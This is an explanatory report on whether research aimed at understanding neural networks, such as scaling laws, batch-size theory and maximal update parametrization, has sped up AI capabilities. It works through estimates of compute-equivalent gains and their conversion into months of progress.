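# Has safety research aimed at understanding AI models sped up AI capabilities?

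## What counts as a speed-up and how it is measured

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some safety researchers try to understand what a neural network computes between input and output, what it learns during training, and how its abilities change as it gets larger. Engineers train a network rather than writing its behaviour by hand, so even they often cannot explain why it does what it does. Safety researchers hope that better explanations would help them find dangerous flaws before a model goes into use.

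The same explanation might help someone build a stronger model. An engineer who knows which part of a network does the useful computation can enlarge that part or make it more efficient. Safety researchers use the term "capability externality" for this side effect, in which work meant for safety increases what AI systems can do or how soon they can do it. It matters most to people who want safety work to outpace capability work, because their time is limited. A finding that brings very capable systems forward by six months leaves everyone six months less to prepare for them. The finding may still be worth it, depending on how much time is lost, and critics and defenders of the research disagree about whether that loss is substantial or close to zero.

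### Models, training and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine these probabilities. In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters over a very large body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

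Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this example. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same task and argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that this process produces.

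Developers call this stage pretraining. It is followed by post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

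Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Compute requires money and chips, so a natural measure of how good a method is would be the amount of compute it needs to reach a given loss.

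Most leading language models are transformers, or combine transformer layers with layers that need less compute. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information from those with high weights. One head may give most weight to the previous token, and another to the noun that a pronoun refers to. The intermediate numbers a model computes are called its activations. They change with the text, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

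### Motive and content

Safety research is defined by its motive, which is to reduce the risks of AI. Research is understanding-oriented if it directly aims to explain how models learn or compute, whatever the explanation is for. Much of interpretability, the study of a trained model's internal computations, is both. Most deep learning theory is understanding-oriented but not safety research. Its researchers want to explain a puzzling technology or train large networks with less trial and error, and few of them mention risk. Plenty of safety research, such as testing for dangerous abilities, doesn't explain how a model works internally.

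It is easy to confuse the claim that understanding AI models helps capabilities with the claim that safety research does. Suppose that a theorem about very wide networks saves a company half its compute. If nobody involved was doing safety research, this shows only the first claim. It still bears indirectly on the second, since interpretability researchers hope to produce similar knowledge, which might have similar by-products.

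Sorting work by its effects is even harder. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted a definition that a law or voluntary commitment could use to limit the compute companies devote to improving AI. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify activities by whether they will actually improve capabilities. Their definition leans towards counting too much as capabilities work, and it treats activities that use little compute as negligible. That seems sensible for a cap on compute, but it would be a bad rule for tracing externalities, since a theoretical result can take almost no compute to find and later save a great deal of it.

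Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the usual example of safety work that helped products. Safety researchers did much to develop it, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell. It falls outside this report's question because it is a method for shaping a model's behaviour, not for explaining how the model learns or computes.

### Five questions for a case

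Five questions help to judge whether a given piece of research sped anything up.

1. What did the authors want? Papers usually state an aim, though a researcher at an AI company can want safer models and better ones at once.
2. Did the work influence a later design, on the record? The best evidence is a design paper whose authors explain that a finding gave them the idea. A bare citation is much weaker, since authors also cite for background or out of courtesy.
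3. Do leading models use the design? A method that wins on small test models and goes no further has not brought strong AI any closer.
4. How large is the gain?
5. Would the advance have come anyway, and how much later?

Adoption is difficult to check from outside a company. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." Evidence on adoption therefore comes largely from developers who publish their models' weights and describe the architecture. Companies that do not publish this information may use the same methods, or may have found something better years ago.

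The hardest of the five questions is whether an advance would have come anyway, because nobody can observe the world in which the paper did not appear. The closest available evidence is independent rediscovery. Backpropagation, the method used to work out how to adjust each parameter in a network, is a well-known case. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying algorithm in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in a 1974 thesis, and several people arrived at versions of it in the 1980s before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Without any one of them, the field would probably still have had backpropagation by the end of the 1980s.

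When two groups independently reach the same result, the gap between their dates gives a rough upper limit on how much the earlier group sped things up. But once a result is public, others stop looking for it, so the lack of a second discovery is weak evidence of how long one would have taken. A company may also have had the result earlier without publishing it. And one group may derive a design from theory that another could have found by trying many variants, given enough compute. These points all suggest that the result would have come anyway, but that conclusion is too easy to reach, because nearly every discovery looks inevitable afterwards and some useful ideas have gone unused for years.

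### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain is a more or less standard measure of the size of an advance. If training with method A takes compute C to reach some level of performance, and training with method B takes C/f to reach the same level, then B has a compute-equivalent gain of f over A. For example, if A takes 10²⁴ FLOP and B takes 5 × 10²³, then f = 2.

A single number may not be enough to describe the gain, however, because the same change can save a different share of compute at different scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C). They compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time while keeping a running memory. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one,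 and they put the figure at about 77 for the larger training runs of 2017. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that some methods help little or even do harm at small scale and pay off only in large runs. An academic test on a small model can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of what a leading company would gain from the same idea.

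Separate gains also do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one at a time, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9×, not the 21.7× that multiplying the individual gains would give. If two papers each report a gain of 1.5×, the combined gain may therefore be well under 2.25×.

The definition also covers only training, so a method that makes a finished model cheaper to run or easier to control can have considerable commercial value but no compute-equivalent gain.

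### From a gain to months

A gain of 2× means little to someone who thinks in dates. To convert it, one can ask how long ordinary progress takes to deliver the same saving. Suppose that each year the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor g. After t months it has fallen by g^(t/12). Setting that equal to the gain and solving for t gives

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(g).

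The result then depends on g, and estimates of g differ a lot. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. In the formula, a model's effective size and effective amount of data grow exponentially with the year of publication, even when the real size and data stay the same. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. This halving time gives a g of about 2.7 and means that a 2× gain equals 8.4 months of progress by definition. The estimate leaves out post-training.

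The estimate may also be too high. Newer, more efficient models tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of efficiency and compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. They report that the estimate by Ho and colleagues comes to roughly 22,000× for 2012 to 2023 as a whole. Dividing that by ten lowers the yearly factor from about 2.5 to about 2, so a 2× gain would equal roughly a year of progress.

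A later estimate supports the opposite conclusion. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single capability scale. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same and only the size changes, they found that capability rose by 0.168 units for each e-fold increase in compute. They also found that the leading models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute explained. This implies yearly progress equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. At that rate, a 2× gain equals 4.6 months of progress.

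The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 1× to 50× a year across the three Llama families. At 50× a year, a doubling equals about two months of progress. At 1× there is no progress, so a doubling can't be converted into time. Ho and colleagues got about 9× a year when they followed the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models. The method also assumes that gains do not depend on scale, which the comparison of LSTMs and transformers gives reason to doubt.

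*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher range of 16× to 60× a year for "catch-up" progress, meaning the reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and follows only the most compute-efficient models over time.

| Estimate of the trend | Yearly factor | A 2× gain equals | A 1.1× gain equals |
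|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: most capable models | 6 | 4.6 months | 0.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: best algorithms | 9 | 3.8 months | 0.5 months |
| MIRI, low end: catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 3.0 months | 0.4 months |
| MIRI, high end: catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 2.0 months | 0.3 months |

The faster the field moves, the fewer months a given gain equals. Even the recent estimates may be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either more compute or better methods can produce such a drop, so the curve alone does not give a new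 value of g. If better methods account for much of the drop, a doubling now equals less time than the older rates imply.

These months are an equivalent, and nobody has measured a calendar effect of that length. The yearly factor combines many separate insights, so a 2× gain at the sixfold rate equals 4.6 months of the usual progress and may be part of that progress rather than an addition to it. The effect is smaller still if someone else would soon have found the same method. If another group would have found it three months later, a gain worth 4.6 months brings no model forward by more than three months, and after that the field is where it would have been anyway, unless the early models themselves sped up later research. The equivalent is best read as a rough upper limit on how much later progress would have come without the finding, and only for developers who adopted it.

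How much any insight can matter depends on how much AI progress comes from better methods rather than bigger computers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find and test better methods.

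This is one company's account of its own models, but Anthropic knows its own training compute, which outside researchers have to guess. The account means that any contribution from understanding-oriented research would matter more, but it doesn't show that such research produced the progress. "Algorithmic" progress includes many things, among them cleaner training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributes more of the recent gains in pretraining to cleaner data than to better model recipes.

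It also covers reinforcement learning, whose gains pretraining loss doesn't capture. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's figures show nearly identical pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from pretraining loss would have shown almost no difference between the three models.

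## Scaling laws and how training compute is divided

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide whether to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and whether to process the text in a few big portions or many small ones. Engineers used to settle these questions mostly by trial and error. Starting in 2018, a group at OpenAI looked for formulas to answer them in advance. Their work probably changed how companies train neural networks more than any other attempt to understand them, and several of the researchers cared about AI safety.

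### Batch size

At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move the parameters to reduce the loss on that batch. It then moves them slightly in that direction. Developers can split a large batch across many chips, so larger batches make training faster. The benefit runs out beyond some size, and before 2018 developers had little guidance on what that size was. Image classifiers could use batches of tens of thousands of pictures, while OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 could use batches of more than a million moments of play.

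McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained the limit with a simple argument. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so doubling the batch helps about as much as taking twice as many steps. A very large batch already gives a nearly exact estimate, so doubling it only wastes compute. The change should come roughly where the noise is as large as the signal, at a batch size of

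B = tr(Σ) / |G|².

G is the true gradient, |G|² is its squared length, and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components across examples. This ratio is called the gradient noise scale. A developer can measure it during an ordinary training run with almost no extra computation.

They also found a formula for the trade-off between time and compute. Let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples that a model needs to reach some level of performance, and let S_min and E_min be the smallest possible values of each. Then

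(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is the minimum number of training examples divided by the minimum number of training steps, or E_min/S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum examples. With batches a tenth as large, training takes 11 times the minimum steps but only 1.1 times the minimum examples. With batches ten times as large, the two figures swap.

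The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks whose critical batch sizes varied by six orders of magnitude. With this prediction, developers can do less searching for a good batch size and can shorten a training run considerably. But it has little effect on compute-equivalent gain, because the formula implies that the smallest batches use the least compute.

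Google Research was studying the same limits at the same time. Its paper *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* reports that the size of a dataset does not always explain how large a batch it can support, and that small changes to the training algorithm can raise the limit a lot. Google's study was a broad experimental survey and did not duplicate OpenAI's theory, but engineers would still have had a fair idea of the limits without OpenAI's paper.

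### What the researchers wanted

The same three researchers announced the result in OpenAI's blog post *How AI training scales* (2018), which is unusually open about side effects. They wrote that parallel training "significantly affects the speed at which AI capabilities can progress", since it allows stronger models and faster experiments. They also expected their findings to help explain why training compute kept growing, and concluded from this that capabilities might rise rapidly within a few years and that this made safety research urgent. They argued that policymakers would need such measures to predict what future systems could do.

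The paper gives more ordinary reasons for the work, which were to understand how learning depends on compute and data and to save developers from guessing at batch sizes. The researchers thank Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, for initial ideas.

The next step was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), whose introduction and discussion do not mention safety. The paper presents the work as science and compares its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules. Its practical conclusions favour building larger models. Kaplan and colleagues expected such models to keep performing better and recommended further work on spreading them over many chips.

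Four of the paper's ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Three of them had also written the batch-size paper. Anthropic's founders gave safety as a main reason for starting the company, but the written record doesn't show that the whole programme was safety research. In 2018 the researchers said they wanted foresight, partly for the sake of safety, and they knew that their findings were relevant to the speed of progress. In 2020 they gave only scientific and practical reasons for the work.

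### Finding the best split

Kaplan and his co-authors trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly along power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

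A scaling law like this can also tell a developer how large a model to train. The calculation is easiest to follow in a later form of the law, from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper by researchers at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. (This E is unrelated to the E in the batch-size formula.) The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

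With a compute budget C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). A larger model shrinks the second term but leaves compute for fewer tokens, so the third term grows. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that point, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost. Solving for N and D gives

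N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and a developer with four times the compute should double the model and double the text.

Kaplan's group had reached a very different answer in 2020, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They used a formula with training steps in place of tokens and found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. On their advice, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

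### Gopher and Chinchilla

The DeepMind team tested this advice with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to all their results. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. This gives the well-known rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

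DeepMind already had a large model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. The three methods implied that the best model for the compute used to train Gopher would have between 40 and 70 billion. The team trained a model at the top of that range, called Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
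| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Predicted extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Predicted extra loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Average score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Average score on BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The two rows of predicted loss come from putting each model's size and amount of training text into the fitted formula, with α = 0.34, β = 0.28, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Gopher's limited training text added about five times as much to its predicted loss as its limited size did, so making it even larger would have reduced the loss very little.

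MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of them, equally well in two and worse in four. It also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests Hoffmann and colleagues tried. In 2021, a panel of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that figure in March 2022. But the forecasts were too low even before the new split, since Gopher had already beaten the one for June 2022.

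The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens and a different mix of data. The team could afford only these two runs at full scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and disputed the confidence intervals of the third method, which put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. That interval is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. The broad conclusion has held up much better than the precise estimates.

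### Why Kaplan's exponents were wrong

The learning rate schedule turned out to explain very little of the difference between Kaplan's results and Hoffmann's, though Hoffmann's team had reasonably suspected it. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for runs of every length.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its suspected faults one at a time. It analysed more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for model size after each change, on one of the paper's two datasets.

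| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, because the curves looked cleaner without them. They also left out the compute of the last layer, which turns vectors back into predictions. That layer uses little of a large model's compute but as much as 90% of the compute in the smallest models, so leaving it out distorted the slope of the fitted line.

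Training begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's group fixed the warmup at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A small model's ideal training run could end before the warmup did, so the model needed extra text to finish the warmup. This made small models seem to need more data than they do, so large models seemed to need less additional text in comparison.

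The last fault was using a single batch size for all models, which left the small ones with too few training steps. Kaplan's group knew about this one and corrected for it using the critical batch size from their 2018 work. The correction lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, which was still far from the later value of 0.5.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to leaving embedding parameters out of the count, combined with the small size of the models. This fits the results of Porian and colleagues, since both faults matter less as models grow.

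"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) warned that its laws had no solid theory behind them, which made it hard to know when to trust them. It also noted that two of the laws contradicted each other at very large scale and so must fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP). It said this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months after the paper, used a bit more than a third of the estimated limit.

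### How much compute the better split saves

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Training therefore used 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the same compute could train a model with √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens.

Under the fitted formula, a model with the better split (32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens) has the same predicted loss as GPT-3. Training it takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.6 times less than training GPT-3.

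Two groups have made similar calculations for the whole field. Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated how much compute a developer would save by following the DeepMind law to reach the lowest loss available under Kaplan's law. The saving was 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 and 4× for models the size of Google's PaLM, or roughly 2× to 4× for the leading models of the time. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the DeepMind formula was correct and calculated how much efficiency a developer would lose by following Kaplan's split. They got 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They describe that amount of compute as the 2023 level, but it is a point on the trend for notable models in general, and GPT-3 had used 24 times as much in 2020.

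The saving depends heavily on scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules are equally good at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, near the range Kaplan's group studied. The gain is about 1.8× at 10²¹ FLOP and 3.4× at 10²², and for very large runs it grows roughly with the square root of compute.

Both estimates assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models outsiders don't know whether they did. Ho and colleagues think that the leading developers came close, since GPT-3 used 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM 1.4. But this depends on the version of the rule. The version that Gundlach and colleagues use would have put GPT-3's budget into a model with roughly 510 billion parameters, trained on only 100 billion tokens. OpenAI trained a much smaller model on more data. A developer who followed the rule exactly at GPT-3's scale would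 have used about 11 times as much compute as necessary, while the real GPT-3 used about 3 times as much. The agreement between the published estimates is therefore partly luck, although a gain of around 3× seems about right for the large models that companies built.

The formula from the previous section converts 3.7× into about 16 months of progress if the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or about 9 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The slower rate fits this case better because it describes pretraining up to 2023. But 16 months is an upper limit, and there are reasons to think the true effect was much smaller.

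### Correcting an error that researchers had spread

DeepMind's Chinchilla research partly corrected a mistake that came from earlier scaling research. The DeepMind team says developers responded to Kaplan's law by training larger and larger models, often on about 300 billion tokens, as with GPT-3. The five large models the team lists from before Chinchilla were trained on between 0.5 and 1.7 tokens per parameter. Without Kaplan's law, developers might not have trained such large models on so little data, and there would have been less to gain from correcting the mistake.

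The strength of this objection depends on what developers would have done without the 2020 advice. According to Kaplan and colleagues, researchers before 2020 typically trained smaller models until they had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that following their rule would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, a gain of 2.9×. But this figure comes from the same fits that later proved faulty, so it may be too high. The older practice also used more text per parameter, and DeepMind later moved in that direction. The 2020 advice was probably an improvement or harmless at the scale of GPT-2, but it may well have been worse than the older practice at the scale of GPT-3 and Gopher.

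On efficiency alone, the objection mostly succeeds. The 2020 and 2022 papers together gained less than the second appears to have gained by itself, and the first may have slowed the leading developers during the 26 months between them. It would be wrong to credit the whole 3.7× to understanding-oriented research, let alone safety research, because the DeepMind paper plainly aims to get the best model out of a given compute budget.

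The correction would probably have come fairly soon without that team. Porian's group recovered the right exponent from runs of at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Any well-funded laboratory could have afforded such runs in 2020. But Porian's group knew what answer to expect, and for two years nobody with the means published the correction, so the low cost alone does not show that a correction was imminent.

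### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers no longer treat that ratio as a target, because a company that serves millions of users also has to pay for running the model. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to read or produce a token, compared with 6N to train on one. Once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has used as much compute as training it.

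A smaller model saves money on each of those tokens. The developer can make up for its size by training it for longer, which adds a one-time cost, while the savings last as long as people use the model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this shift towards small models trained on more text than they would get under the DeepMind law. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats training far past the ratio as a deliberate choice to make models cheap to run. In an extreme example from 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

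Kaplan's group had anticipated the reasoning in 2020. They calculated that a model could be from 0.6 to 2.2 times the ideal size and need only 20% more training compute, and noted that a smaller model would be useful if running costs mattered. So scaling laws still help developers choose a model size, but the aim is now to minimise running costs as well as training compute. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run than Gopher, which its compute-equivalent gain doesn't include. It had a quarter of the parameters, so it needed about a quarter of the compute for each token.

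### Spending on larger models

Scaling laws also gave companies a reason to spend more on training in total, which may have mattered more than how they split compute between model and data. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can usually train its largest model only once, which makes the run risky without a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues' laws predicted that ten times the compute, well used, would lower the loss by about 11%, and the trend showed no sign of weakening at the largest scale they had tried. A company could now fit a curve to small runs and estimate the results of a large one, at least in terms of loss.

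There is decent evidence that this influenced OpenAI. Porian's group say Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper credits the scaling analysis for the decision to train much larger models on fewer tokens than usual. Two of the people who found the law also helped to act on it, since Brown was the paper's first author and Kaplan was a co-author. As for other companies, the DeepMind team wrote that the field kept enlarging its models because it expected them to perform better.

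The evidence about investors and suppliers is thinner. Slides from Hot Chips (2024), a conference for chip designers, include one on "Returns to Scale" from 2018 to 2023 and another on "Predictable Scaling" that cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Someone was evidently making the argument to the people who build the hardware. The slides don't show that it changed anyone's mind, or that anyone would have spent less without it.

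Scaling laws would need only a fairly modest effect on spending to match the entire gain from dividing compute better. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1× a year. If scaling laws brought that growth forward by one year, developers had 4.1 times the compute they would otherwise have had at a given date, which is slightly more than the 3.7× saving from the better division.

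However, the growth in compute began before the scaling laws were published. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, or about elevenfold growth a year. The later figure of 4.1× covers a different set of models, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that growth sped up after 2020. Ho and colleagues place a sharp rise in language-model compute around 2018 and 2019, when GPT-2 appeared and before Kaplan's paper. But steady growth becomes harder to pay for as the sums get larger, and a company would want a better reason to spend a hundred million dollars than to spend one million.

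Researchers outside OpenAI were also finding such laws. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* in December 2017, more than two years before Kaplan's paper. Kaplan's group called this line of work perhaps the closest to their own, and Hestness commented on drafts of OpenAI's batch-size paper. The Baidu team found that data should grow faster than model size, while Kaplan's group found that it should grow more slowly. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had also fitted a joint formula for model and data size by the time Kaplan's paper came out. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, their formula has one term for model size, one for data size and a constant, much like the formula DeepMind used in 2022, and it could be used to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones.

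The fact that loss falls predictably with scale was therefore public by the end of 2017, and a usable formula for both quantities would have existed by 2020 whatever OpenAI did. Yet nobody acted on the Baidu result by training anything like GPT-3. OpenAI added a calculation made specifically for language models, had the money to act on it, and had the same people involved in both the calculation and the training. Kaplan's paper most plausibly sped up capabilities by bringing GPT-3 and its imitations earlier. The speed-up could easily have been several months and perhaps more than a year, but the surviving evidence is not enough to separate the influence of the formulas from that of GPT-2's success, which had already persuaded many at OpenAI that larger models were worth building.

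## Hyperparameter transfer from deep learning theory

Scaling laws help a developer choose how large a model to train and how much text to use. They don't determine other settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the parameters' random starting values. Settings that a developer chooses before training are called hyperparameters, and a bad choice can ruin a training run. Developers can tune a small model by training it dozens of times with different values, but nobody can afford to do that with a very large one.

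Greg Yang and Edward Hu of Microsoft found rules that let the best settings for a small model also work on a large one. They derived the rules from the mathematics of infinitely wide neural networks. This is probably the clearest case of a theory of how networks learn helping people train them. The work was not safety research, since Yang and Hu set out to explain how wide networks learn and later to make tuning cheaper.

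### From infinite width to maximal updates

A network's width is the length of the vectors that pass between its layers. The smallest GPT-3 model had a width of 768 and the largest 12,288. Theorists often study networks of infinite width, because random fluctuations then average out and the equations become easier to solve. In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues used this approach to describe training exactly, but in their limit the hidden layers keep the random features they started with. The limit therefore leaves out the learning of new features, which is largely what makes real networks useful.

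In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021), Yang and Hu examined how initial weights and learning rates could depend on a network's width. They found a single scheme, which they named the maximal update parametrization (μP), in which every layer keeps learning features and nothing diverges as the width goes to infinity.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, introduced the practical idea. If a network's behaviour approaches a limit as it gets wider, its best settings should too. A fairly small network would then have nearly the same best learning rate as one a hundred times larger. The standard rules offer no useful limit of this kind. The paper calls hyperparameter transfer the "first major practical payoff" of the theory Yang had developed in earlier papers. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist,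 so at least one leading developer knew about the method before the public did.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

The paper's simplest example is a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. It takes a number x and returns

f(x) = (V·U) x, where V·U = V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ

and n is the width. Under the standard rules, the input weights U start as random numbers with variance 1, and the output weights V start with variance 1/n. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so V·U starts at around 1 in size whatever the width.

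One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the training example and the loss. The new output is

f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x.

U·U is a sum of n squares, which can't cancel, so it is about n, while V·V is about 1. At a width of 1,000, the step changes the sum in brackets by about 1,000θ through the output weights and about θ through the input weights. At a width of 10,000, the larger change is about 10,000θ, and training diverges.

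Dividing the learning rate by n prevents this, but then the input weights contribute only about θ/n, and a very wide network barely trains its first layer. μP instead gives each layer its own rule. The output weights start with variance 1/n² and have a learning rate of 1/n, and the input weights have a learning rate of n. After one step,

f(x) = (V·U + (θ/n) U·U + θn V·V + θ² U·V) x.

U·U is still about n, and V·V is now about 1/n, so both middle terms come to about θ at any width.

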